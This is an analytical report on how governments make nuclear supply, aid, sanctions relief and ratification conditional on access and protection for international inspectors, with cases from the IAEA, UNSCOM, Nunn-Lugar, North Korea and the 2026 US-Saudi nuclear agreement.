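# How States Use Conditions on Support to Secure Access and Protection for International Inspectors

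## What inspectors need and what states can make conditional

International inspectors check whether states keep their agreements on weapons and dangerous materials. They account for nuclear material, take samples, read records, interview staff and report to an international organisation. An inspectorate, the body or part of an organisation that sends them, has no police force of its own. Its teams work on the territory of a state that can deny them access, and they depend on money and equipment that other states can stop providing.

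For that reason, governments have often given or continued money, goods, sanctions relief, treaty membership or political backing only if the other side met a stated condition about inspection. Most experience with such conditions comes from nuclear and chemical weapons. No international body yet monitors AI compute (the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models, and the data centres that house them), and it is an open question whether the same method could support such a body.

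### Five inspectorates in outline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection to detect diversion of nuclear material. Under its Statute, member states share the administrative costs, including those of safeguards, on a scale that follows the principles of United Nations dues, and the Agency may also accept gifts. A state can keep inspectors out unless it has agreed to accept them by taking part in an Agency project or concluding a safeguards agreement. The Agency consults the state before naming individual inspectors, a procedure known as designation.

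The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first task was to confirm the destruction of declared stocks, which was largely complete by 2020 (Findlay, *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, 2020), and it has been shifting its effort towards the chemical industry. Members pay annual contributions on the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW, *Scale of Assessments for 2026*, 2025). They also reimburse some of the costs of verification on their own territory, and the regular budget for 2021 was €71.7 million (Congressional Research Service, *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*). By joining, a state accepts that any other member may request a challenge inspection at any place under its control. The Convention's Verification Annex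 bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team (Federation of American Scientists copy).

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was one of two temporary commissions that worked in Iraq. The Security Council created it through resolution 687 of April 1991, as part of the cease-fire terms after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM received no assessed contributions (the shares of a regular budget that members must legally pay). Iraq was liable for the costs. While the oil embargo lasted, the money came mainly from frozen Iraqi assets, with some voluntary contributions, and spending reached close to $120 million by the end of 1996, according to the United Nations account of the commission. Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors entry but did so anyway, and the Council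 condemned its refusals in June 1996 and June 1997, according to the United Nations list of resolutions.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, and Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained. The resolution required Iraq to give the new teams immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any site, record or official they chose (Arms Control Association, *UN Resolution 1284*). Iraq was again liable for the costs (United Nations, 1999).

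The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is still provisional because its 1996 treaty has not entered into force. States that have signed the treaty are members even if they have not ratified it, and the organisation depends on its members for funds. Its monitoring system covers the whole globe, so a country cannot avoid being monitored by staying outside the treaty. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so no state has yet had to admit or refuse a CTBTO team under it.

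### Access, information and protection

Access is the right to enter places, see records, take samples or readings and speak to people. Its breadth varies widely. In letters exchanged with the United Nations in May 1991, Iraq, a defeated state, agreed that UNSCOM could move without advance notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record and take samples out of the country. States that wanted help with reactors accepted the terms of the IAEA's Statute, which also provides for access at all times, but only where inspectors need to go to account for the nuclear material supplied and to determine whether the state is keeping its undertakings.

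Terms on handling information set out what inspectors may collect, who may see it, where it is stored and what happens if it leaks. IAEA staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on duty, and they may not take instructions from anyone outside the Agency. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs to do its job, and must take every precaution to protect civil and military secrets.

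Inspectors also need legal and physical protection. Privileges and immunities are legal protections for inspectors, their papers and their equipment, such as freedom from arrest, search and prosecution for official acts. The IAEA Statute promises staff the immunities they need for independent work but leaves the definition to separate agreements with members. Iraq undertook to ensure the physical safety of UNSCOM's personnel alongside the commission's own security.

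A gap in any of these can make the others worthless. The right to enter a plant is of little use to an inspector if the police can arrest her for photographing the equipment, and a state has little reason to open the plant if it expects the photographs to reach a rival.

### What states can hold back

Some support goes to the state that receives inspectors. When the IAEA helps a member obtain reactor fuel or equipment, the member must promise to put the project under safeguards and not to use the help for any military purpose. If the member breaks these terms and does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Agency's Board of Governors can suspend the assistance and call for the return of what the Agency or other members supplied. States can attach similar conditions to money, training, technical advice and sanctions relief. For example, the Security Council was to end its oil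 embargo on Iraq once it agreed that Iraq had met all its disarmament obligations, according to the Arms Control Association.

Other support goes to the inspectorate. A member that withholds its assessed contribution breaks a legal duty, though the penalty is light. At the IAEA, it loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has at times been behind in its payments to the OPCW. Members have more room to set terms on voluntary contributions, because they don't owe the money and can specify its purpose. Governments also lend staff, equipment and intelligence, which can be worth more than the cash they give. The aircraft, facilities and experts lent to UNSCOM were worth roughly twice what the commission spent, and by April 1997 more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had served on its inspection teams. A commission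 that relies this heavily on loans loses much of its capacity if a few governments recall their people.

Ratifying a treaty is a way of supporting a whole regime, and a government can offer to ratify in return for something it wants. States that withhold ratification from the test-ban treaty keep the CTBTO provisional. Findlay points out that until the treaty enters into force, any judgement that a state has broken it can only be political, not legally binding.

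The IAEA may not attach political, economic, military or other conditions to its assistance if they are incompatible with its Statute. It can require safeguards, because the Statute itself prescribes them, but it would struggle to justify demanding that a recipient change its trade policy. This rule applies only to the Agency, so a government that supplies a reactor from its own industry can set further conditions.

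### Who has to meet the condition

The phrase "conditional support" covers three different bargains, and they are easy to confuse because one document often contains more than one of them.

A condition may apply to the inspected state. In resolution 1284, the Security Council expressed its intention to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated with the inspectors in all respects for 120 days.

Conditions can also apply to the inspectorate. The same resolution gave UNMOVIC's chairman 45 days from his appointment to submit an organisational plan for the Council's approval, and called for a staff of international civil servants from the broadest possible range of countries.

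A state may also attach a condition to its own acceptance of inspection. After India reached a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2005, the IAEA had to negotiate special safeguards that, according to Findlay, apply only to the facilities India chose to designate as civilian.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because it determines who has to act. If Iraq blocked a building, Iraq had to open it. If an UNMOVIC inspector had taken orders from his home government, the chairman would have been responsible for dealing with it. India breaks no commitment when it leaves a reactor off its civilian list, so a government that dislikes the result has to reopen the agreement. Negotiators can also make concessions in one bargain to gain something in another, for example by accepting stricter secrecy rules for inspectors in return for entry to more sites.

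### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state that is keeping its promises may still object to inspection, because inspectors rarely learn only whether it is complying. A visit that shows that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off. In its model, one state may arm in secret, while the other monitors it and can respond with a costly action such as counter-arming or war.

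The transparency requirement is that monitoring be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. In slightly simplified notation, this holds when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus a deal creates by sparing both parties an arms race or a war. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once armed, and P is what it would get under punishment. k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the discount on future payoffs. The left side is the reward the arming state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side. Faster or more decisive weapons raise the right side, so they require closer monitoring.

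The security requirement limits how open the inspected state can be. Openness must not reveal so much military information that the monitoring state would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. If openness carried no security risk, the inspected state could always open up further, so a deal would exist however strong the temptation to cheat.

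The severity of the conflict depends on what else is near the things inspectors want to see. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) requires visits to a few large plants. Verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, where the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. Ownership also matters, because inspectors at a civilian firm in a country with a free press learn little that outsiders could not find out anyway.

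Iraq is the paper's hardest case. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing weapons programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

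Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect the regime's security, not because it had something to hide. This is convincing for the years after 1996, when Iraq had already suspended its programmes. It fits the earlier years less well, since by their own account Iraq then concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. The two motives looked the same from outside because both led Iraq to deny inspectors access.

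Careful design can reduce the trade-off between giving inspectors access and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The treaty that followed later in the decade allowed narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Such arrangements, which let inspectors answer their question while protecting unrelated secrets, are called managed access. They also draw criticism from those who want fuller access. When UNSCOM agreed to special terms in 1996 for sites that Iraq considered sensitive, the United States and other allies complained that it had made a concession, according to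 the Washington Institute.

An international inspectorate can partly protect a state's secrets, because a third party could in principle report whether the state complies and reveal nothing more. Both sides must then trust the inspectorate, and the penetration of UNSCOM by intelligence agencies shows how that trust can fail. Conditions on the inspectorate's staffing and secrecy reduce what a state risks by granting access.

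Coe and Vaynman's evidence has limits. They note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. They also chose the settings for variety. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) later studied technology with both civilian and military uses, which Coe and Vaynman treat as harder to monitor. The dilemma there is how to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian value.

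### A simple test, and what it leaves out

The following rule is an aid to exposition and not a finding from the literature. Let V be the value of the support to the state, q the chance that the giver would really withhold it after a refusal, and C the cost of being inspected, exposed secrets included. A state that accepts ends up with V − C. A state that refuses still has a chance of 1 − q of getting the support anyway, worth (1 − q)V on average. Accepting is better when

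qV > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a supply of reactor fuel at $100 million, sees a 60% chance of losing it if it refuses inspectors, and puts the harm from exposed secrets and disruption at $40 million. Its expected loss from refusing, qV, is $60 million, so it lets the inspectors in. If a second supplier appears and the chance of going without fuel falls to 30%, qV drops to $30 million and the government refuses, though the fuel is worth as much as before. It would admit inspectors again if managed access cut the harm to $20 million.

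In practice q is often the weak term. Findlay observes that states are unwilling to specify enforcement measures in advance because they fear becoming the target themselves, and that serious cases end up at the Security Council, where five members hold a veto. Resolution 1284 worked around the veto by making the return of sanctions automatic. Once the Council had suspended sanctions, a report from either chief inspector that Iraq was not cooperating would end the suspension on the fifth working day, unless the Council decided otherwise. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to keep the suspension in place, but any of the five could veto a decision to continue it.

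The test also assumes that the support arrives once the state has accepted. Suppose the government in the example puts the chance of delivery at 70%. Accepting is then worth $70 million minus $40 million, or $30 million, while refusing is worth $40 million, so the government turns the inspectors away even though qV still exceeds C. Iraq had grounds for such doubts in 1999 because, as the Arms Control Association pointed out at the time, the Council had left the meaning of "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion.

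This analysis leaves out reputation. If a supplier overlooks one refusal, every other customer will expect the same treatment, so the supplier has more at stake than one contract. Likewise, a state that gives way may expect further demands.

The formula also leaves out domestic politics, because it treats a government as if everyone in it had the same things to lose from inspection. In the missile talks, the Soviet military resisted inspection until the political leadership concluded that the officers were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than military strength. The leaders could accept inspection because it would mainly embarrass the military.

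The threat of force can make a state more or less willing to accept inspections. A state that expects to be bombed or invaded if it refuses has more to lose than the support, which pushes it towards acceptance. If it expects an attack whatever it does, inspections may help the attacker choose targets, and what the state stands to lose by accepting them (C) can outweigh anything a supplier or donor can offer.

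## Nuclear supply and aid given in return for inspection

International nuclear inspection began as a condition of nuclear supply. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would share nuclear material for civilian use, and over the following years the United States signed supply agreements with dozens of countries. These agreements typically let American officials check how the buyer used what it received. The Statute of the IAEA made the same exchange of supply for inspection available through an international body.

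### The bargain in the IAEA Statute

Article III of the IAEA Statute gives the Agency three ways to gain access to a country. The Agency applies safeguards to whatever it supplies or arranges for a member to supply, to a deal between other states when the parties ask, and to any of a state's own nuclear activities when that state asks. All three depend on consent, but a government that needs reactor fuel has a practical reason to give it.

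Under Article XI, a member requesting help explains the purpose and extent of its project, and the Agency may send experts to examine it if the member agrees. The Board of Governors then considers whether the project is useful and feasible, and whether the member has adequate plans and funds. If the Board approves, the project agreement sets the charges and terms of delivery, and the recipient makes commitments on military use and safeguards.

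Article XII turns those undertakings into rights for the Agency. The Agency reviews the design of reactors and specialised equipment, and can refuse approval if the design would serve a military purpose or make safeguards ineffective. It can require operating records and progress reports. It must also approve the method for reprocessing used fuel, the chemical step that separates plutonium, and can require the state to deposit surplus plutonium with it to prevent stockpiling. Inspectors may question anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. The host government may send officials to accompany them, provided the escorts do not delay the work.

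These rights cover only the project. If a country builds a second reactor with its own equipment and fuels it with its own uranium, the Agency has no right under the project agreement to inspect it.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the breach continues, the Board can suspend aid and recall materials. In June 1994 it suspended all but medical aid to North Korea after the country unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The aid was worth little to a government that may have been hiding bomb material, and North Korea left the Agency three days later.

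Recalling materials is harder than stopping aid. A state can ship unused fuel back, but a reactor that has run for years is intensely radioactive and therefore hard to return, and its engineers' training cannot be returned at all.

The Agency never became the large supplier its founders imagined. Its first project, in 1959, provided Japan with three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a research reactor, but most buyers dealt directly with governments. The Statute may have encouraged this, because a member that gives nuclear material to the Agency has no right to choose the project that receives it. A government that wanted to pick its customers and set its own terms therefore had good reason to sell to them directly.

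### From supplied items to all nuclear material

In 1965 the IAEA adopted a general safeguards system, known by its document number, INFCIRC/66. It applied to particular reactors and materials, and later revisions extended it to fuel plants. Plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor also came under safeguards, but a neighbouring plant that the country had built without outside help did not.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed how conditions on individual items could fail. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided the reactor's heavy water (a form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium). India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and called the test a peaceful explosion. The suppliers had not required IAEA inspection.

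By then, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, already required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, wherever it came from. The IAEA's model agreement for these members, INFCIRC/153, set out what the Agency calls comprehensive safeguards and exporters call full-scope safeguards. However, the treaty left a gap because its members could still sell to countries that had not joined, as long as safeguards covered the exported goods and the material used in them.

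The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 closed this gap for American exports. After a grace period of about two years, a country without nuclear weapons had to have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities before it could receive American reactors or fuel. The law applied even to existing supply agreements. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station, and India maintained that a later American law could not change the contract. President Carter approved more fuel in 1980 over strong opposition in Congress, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier. India kept Tarapur under safeguards and continued to exclude inspectors from its military facilities.

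Canada lost business over the same condition. At the end of the 1970s, it offered to sell Argentina a reactor if Argentina accepted full-scope safeguards. Argentina instead bought a reactor from West Germany and a heavy-water plant from Switzerland, which required narrower safeguards.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an association of exporting governments formed after India's test, adopted full-scope safeguards as a common condition of supply only in 1992, 14 years after the American law. By then, inspectors had discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it declared to the IAEA. The new rule exempted existing contracts and supplies needed for safety.

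The rule is hard to credit with the successes of that period, because Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all signed full-scope agreements in 1991, the year before the NSG adopted it. West Germany, an important supplier to Argentina and Brazil, had announced its own full-scope condition in 1990, which may have contributed. But Argentina and Brazil had also returned to civilian government and were ending their nuclear rivalry, and South Africa was dismantling its bombs as apartheid ended.

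### The Additional Protocol as a term of supply

Under comprehensive safeguards, inspectors still mainly checked material that the state had declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA finalised in 1997, also requires states that accept it to give the Agency information about uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also request "complementary access" to places the state has not declared, to resolve inconsistencies or check that nothing is hidden there.

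The NPT does not require the Additional Protocol, so suppliers have tried to make it a condition of trade. In 2011 the NSG adopted it as a condition for exporting equipment for enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can produce material for a bomb. The NSG's guidelines are not legally binding, and they allow a country to receive the technology while it is still moving towards a protocol, if it has appropriate safeguards with the IAEA, including a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA Board. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants, have such a system.

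The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, have ratified protocols. *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* (Carlson, 2026) counts protocols in 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities, or about 85%. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Syria and Iran are among the states without one in operation.

These figures do not show that suppliers caused the change. Roughly 100 states already had a protocol in force before the NSG adopted its rule in 2011, and very few of them were trying to buy enrichment technology. European Union members brought theirs into force together in 2004 as a common policy. States with nuclear facilities may have faced more pressure from suppliers, but they also had more reason to reassure their neighbours. Separating these influences would require comparing similar states, some seeking nuclear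 supplies and some not, before and after a supplier changed its terms. The individual agreements are more informative than the totals because they show what each buyer had to accept.

### What the Emirates and India accepted

American nuclear agreements take their name from Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lists nine conditions for a partner country. The conditions include full-scope safeguards for states without nuclear weapons, American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses supplied material, and an American right to demand the return of supplies after a nuclear test or a safeguards violation. The list does not include the Additional Protocol, but a provision of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 in effect requires it for new agreements. The president can proceed without it by sending Congress a report that explains why.

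The United Arab Emirates accepted much stricter terms in 2009. It agreed to have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory, and to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American companies could export reactors or fuel. If it breaks the promise on enrichment, the United States may end cooperation and ask for the return of what it supplied. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard". If the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East better terms, the Emirates can ask for consultations on amending their own agreement to match.

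In September 2008, the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India from the full-scope rule, allowing nuclear trade with a country that had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. The United States wanted a closer strategic partnership with India and access to its market. In return, India continued its moratorium on testing, promised not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology, and planned to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It also accepted a version of the Additional Protocol that critics consider weak.

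Because foreign fuel for its Tarapur reactors had been cut off in the past, India used the preamble to its 2009 safeguards agreement to reserve the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. India sees this as protection against another cut-off, while critics think it could become an excuse to withdraw reactors from inspection.

American officials argued that the exemption would lead to reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal was completed in 2008.

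### The Saudi agreement

The Saudi negotiations lasted more than a decade because the kingdom refused to accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement that requires neither. This is the clearest recent case of a supplier dropping an inspection condition it had long demanded.

As of 4 December 2026, the US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement had not entered into force. The Trump administration submitted it to Congress on 24 August, but the 90-day review began only on 14 September and was due to end on 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The agreement can then take effect through an exchange of diplomatic letters unless both chambers vote against it. The president could veto such a vote, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds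 of each chamber. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported that aides expected a close Senate vote but doubted there was enough support to override a veto.

Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the protocol. The IAEA would carry out the agreement, and its Board must approve it before nuclear cooperation can start. Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of the sites where the kingdom works with the United States, describe each building involved, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. Inspectors can enter those sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on site, and take environmental samples.

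Supporters and critics disagree about how close the inspection powers tied to the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement come to those of an Additional Protocol. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told reporters in September that the Agency's powers over enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion would be "very, very similar" to the protocol's, though he called the full protocol the ideal arrangement (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). The Arms Control Association objects in *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that the powers apply only at sites of American-Saudi cooperation and don't include complementary access to undeclared places.

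Both descriptions can be accurate, since Grossi was talking about kinds of activity and the Association about locations. If satellite images revealed an unexplained industrial building a hundred kilometres from the nearest listed site, the IAEA could request access to it under an Additional Protocol. Under the bilateral agreement, the two governments would consult the Agency about how to resolve its question. The Agency could also ask for a special inspection under the kingdom's ordinary safeguards agreement, but such inspections are exceptional, and North Korea refused one in 1993. Iraq's secret programme is the obvious reason to worry about this gap.

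Carlson goes further and argues that no country has a legitimate reason to refuse the protocol, and that a request for weaker safeguards suggests the country wants to keep the nuclear option open. His argument is too strong as a general rule, because inspection can expose secrets unrelated to a banned weapon, as Coe and Vaynman showed. That objection is much weaker in the Saudi case because the protocol provides for managed access. Saudi leaders have also said publicly that they would seek a bomb if Iran obtained one.

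The provisions on enrichment add to the concern. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If they then agree to it in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5% at first, and up to 20% after another study. Reactor fuel normally needs less than 5%, while reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another partner after ten years if the initial study opposed enrichment. Such a plant would presumably fall outside the bilateral agreement, so an unfavourable study could eventually leave inspectors with less access than a favourable one.

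Two side letters that the administration sent to Congress remain classified, so the public cannot check whether they contain further terms on enrichment.

The agreement's fit with the NSG's 2011 guidelines is also doubtful. Washington could argue that safeguards run by the IAEA and approved by its Board meet the exception. But the exception applies while a protocol is pending, and Saudi Arabia has not committed to adopting one. The administration's assessment to Congress does not discuss the guidelines.

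The day after the signing was announced, Trump wrote that approval also depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text of the nuclear agreement contains no such condition. The United States was also seeking a preferred position for American companies. A supplier can demand only so much in return for what it offers, so each of these demands makes it harder to insist on inspection as well, which may help explain why the protocol was dropped.

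The three sets of terms differ most in what they let inspectors see beyond the supplied goods.

| Buyer | Enrichment and reprocessing | Reach of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | None on its territory | All nuclear material, plus an Additional Protocol |
| India, 2008 | Keeps its own plants, including military ones | Facilities that India lists as civilian, plus a limited protocol |
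| Saudi Arabia, 2026 (not in force as of 4 December) | Possible after a joint study and written agreement | All nuclear material, plus extra access at American-Saudi sites |

### Nunn-Lugar: aid with auditors

As the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, the United States began paying to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the law, which allowed the government to spend up to $400 million from the defence budget in the first year. The president first had to certify that the recipient was committed to several things, including spending its own money on disarmament, complying with arms control agreements and helping the United States verify the destruction it funded.

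Under a June 1992 agreement with Russia, Americans could examine how Russia used the equipment and services that the United States had paid for, on site where possible, and inspect the related records. They were auditors from the donor government, not international inspectors, and had no general right to look around the bases where the equipment was kept.

Russia also took on most of the legal risk. It agreed not to bring claims against the United States, its staff or its contractors for damage or injuries arising from the work, and to protect them against claims by others. Without this protection, an American company dismantling missiles full of toxic fuel could have faced ruinous lawsuits in Russian courts after a single accident. American government employees had the same privileges and immunities as the administrative and technical staff of an embassy, including immunity from criminal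 prosecution. Russia agreed not to tax the aid or charge customs duties on it, so that money meant for dismantling missiles would not go to the Russian treasury.

The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads across the former Soviet Union. Arms control treaties already required many of these reductions, so the aid does not account for all of them.

Audit rights did not prevent every failure. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of toxic rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel for space launches, leaving none for the plant to process. At Mayak in the Urals, the United States paid for a large store for plutonium from dismantled weapons, but the two governments were still arguing over what Americans could measure there when the building was finished in 2003. Russia feared that detailed measurements would reveal warhead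 designs, while the United States wanted evidence that the plutonium really came from weapons. The dispute would have been easier to settle before the United States paid for the building.

The United States also found it painful to enforce its own conditions. A donor cannot credibly threaten to cancel a project it needs as much as the recipient does. In 2002 the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was complying with the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which by law blocked new projects. Work that reduced the danger to Americans therefore stopped until Congress let the president waive the requirement.

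Russia let the agreement expire in June 2013. Its officials said the country could now pay for its own disarmament and no longer accepted terms they considered one-sided, especially those on liability and access to sensitive sites. The conditions had changed little in two decades, but Russia had gone from near bankruptcy to large oil revenues and needed the money much less.

A narrower arrangement replaced it, based on a multilateral agreement for nuclear clean-up in Russia. The new arrangement allowed claims against individuals who caused harm intentionally, and it excluded the dismantling of missiles and chemical weapons, which Russia took over. Nuclear security work continued for another year and a half, until Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation in late 2014 after relations collapsed over Ukraine.

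### North Korea: inspection in stages

North Korea had already refused to meet its inspection obligations when the United States bargained with it. The country had joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992. Inspectors soon found that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples. In 1993 North Korea rejected the IAEA's request for a special inspection and announced that it would leave the treaty.

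The Agreed Framework of October 1994 provided energy in return for a freeze and a delayed inspection. The United States agreed to organise the supply of two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The schedule for inspection was tied to the construction of the reactors.

Within a month, North Korea had to stop its existing reactor, its reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors, and the IAEA would monitor the freeze. Once the contract to supply new reactors was signed, ordinary inspections would resume at facilities outside the freeze. The hardest obligation was to satisfy the IAEA about past plutonium production, which North Korea had to do when a significant part of the reactor project was complete but before the key nuclear components arrived. It would finish dismantling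 the old facilities when the new reactors were complete.

This order meant that North Korea could keep its nuclear history secret until it saw the reactors being built, and the suppliers could withhold the most valuable parts until North Korea disclosed that history. The freeze also immediately stopped plutonium production at known facilities while construction went ahead.

The exchange was vulnerable because a delay in one part delayed everything after it. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, although the target for completion was 2003. The IAEA had estimated that investigating North Korea's past nuclear activities would take three to four years, so Washington wanted North Korea to start cooperating early. North Korea maintained that it had no obligation to do so until construction reached the agreed milestone. In October 2002 American officials accused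 it of running a secret enrichment programme. The suppliers stopped delivering fuel oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. The suppliers never delivered the key components, and the IAEA never carried out the full inspection.

An earlier dispute had tested whether aid could secure access to a site outside the declared programme. In August 1998 news reports revealed that American intelligence suspected there was a nuclear facility in tunnels at Kumchang-ri, north-west of North Korea's main nuclear complex. North Korea denied this and demanded $300 million for a visit, which the United States refused to pay. In March 1999 the two countries agreed on access, with the first visit in May and more to follow. The United States said it would take a step to improve political and economic relations.

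Afterwards, the United States also committed 100,000 tonnes of food to a potato-growing project, and some accounts include about 500,000 tonnes more given through the World Food Programme. Washington denied any link, describing the food as humanitarian aid for a country that had suffered famine. The need was real, and the United States had given food before the dispute, but the timing led many observers to see the food as payment.

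The American team found a large, unfinished and mostly empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that it held neither a plutonium reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and that its layout was poorly suited to either, though North Korea could have adapted it with substantial changes. A second visit in May 2000 found no significant change. North Korea had nine months between the first news reports and the first visit, which was long enough to remove equipment, but hiding all traces of a reactor under construction would have been much harder.

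The denial that food was a condition meant that the United States could not openly stop food aid when a visit went badly. The agreement on the site also gave Americans no right to enter the next suspicious tunnel. But a written link between food and access would have meant using hunger as leverage, and might have encouraged North Korea to invent suspicious sites to sell access to them.

### When a buyer can go elsewhere

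Supply conditions are weaker when the buyer can turn to another supplier, and even a common rule depends on how each exporter interprets its exceptions. France replaced the United States as Tarapur's fuel supplier in 1982. When the common rule of 1992 ended French supply, China, which had not yet joined the NSG, delivered fuel instead. Russia was already a member when it sent fuel in 2001, relying on the safety exception, although most other members rejected its reading of the rule. China joined the group in 2004 and later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which has no full-scope safeguards, maintaining that an earlier agreement covered the reactors.

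A country with a choice of nuclear suppliers may accept a strict condition if it gives up little by doing so. Several countries wanted to build the United Arab Emirates' reactors, and a South Korean consortium won the contract in December 2009. The Emirates still accepted the American "gold standard", a commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. They did so partly because the Korean design contained American technology, so Washington's permission still mattered. They also had no enrichment industry to protect, and they wanted to reassure their neighbours and strengthen their relationship with the United States.

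For most of the period between 1992 and 2008, the major exporters largely refused to sell India new reactors, and by the end its nuclear power stations were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. India still would not accept inspection of its weapons facilities, and the suppliers changed their rule instead. Though nearly united, they could only make electricity scarcer in India, and they had nothing to offer that the government valued more than its nuclear weapons.

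Saudi Arabia has alternatives to U.S. reactor suppliers. Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian companies were approved bidders in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the agreement keeps the kingdom from building its programme with China and Russia. As a senator, he wrote a bill that would have required the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment.

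His argument is weaker for enrichment than for reactors. China and Russia both cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy, but neither has supplied it with enrichment technology. Under the NSG's guidelines, both should require a protocol or a comparable arrangement. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, which gives it a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. The United States could have required the protocol for enrichment while competing for reactor contracts on easier terms. It dropped the demand before any rival had offered enrichment technology, so nobody knows whether Saudi Arabia would have found another supplier.

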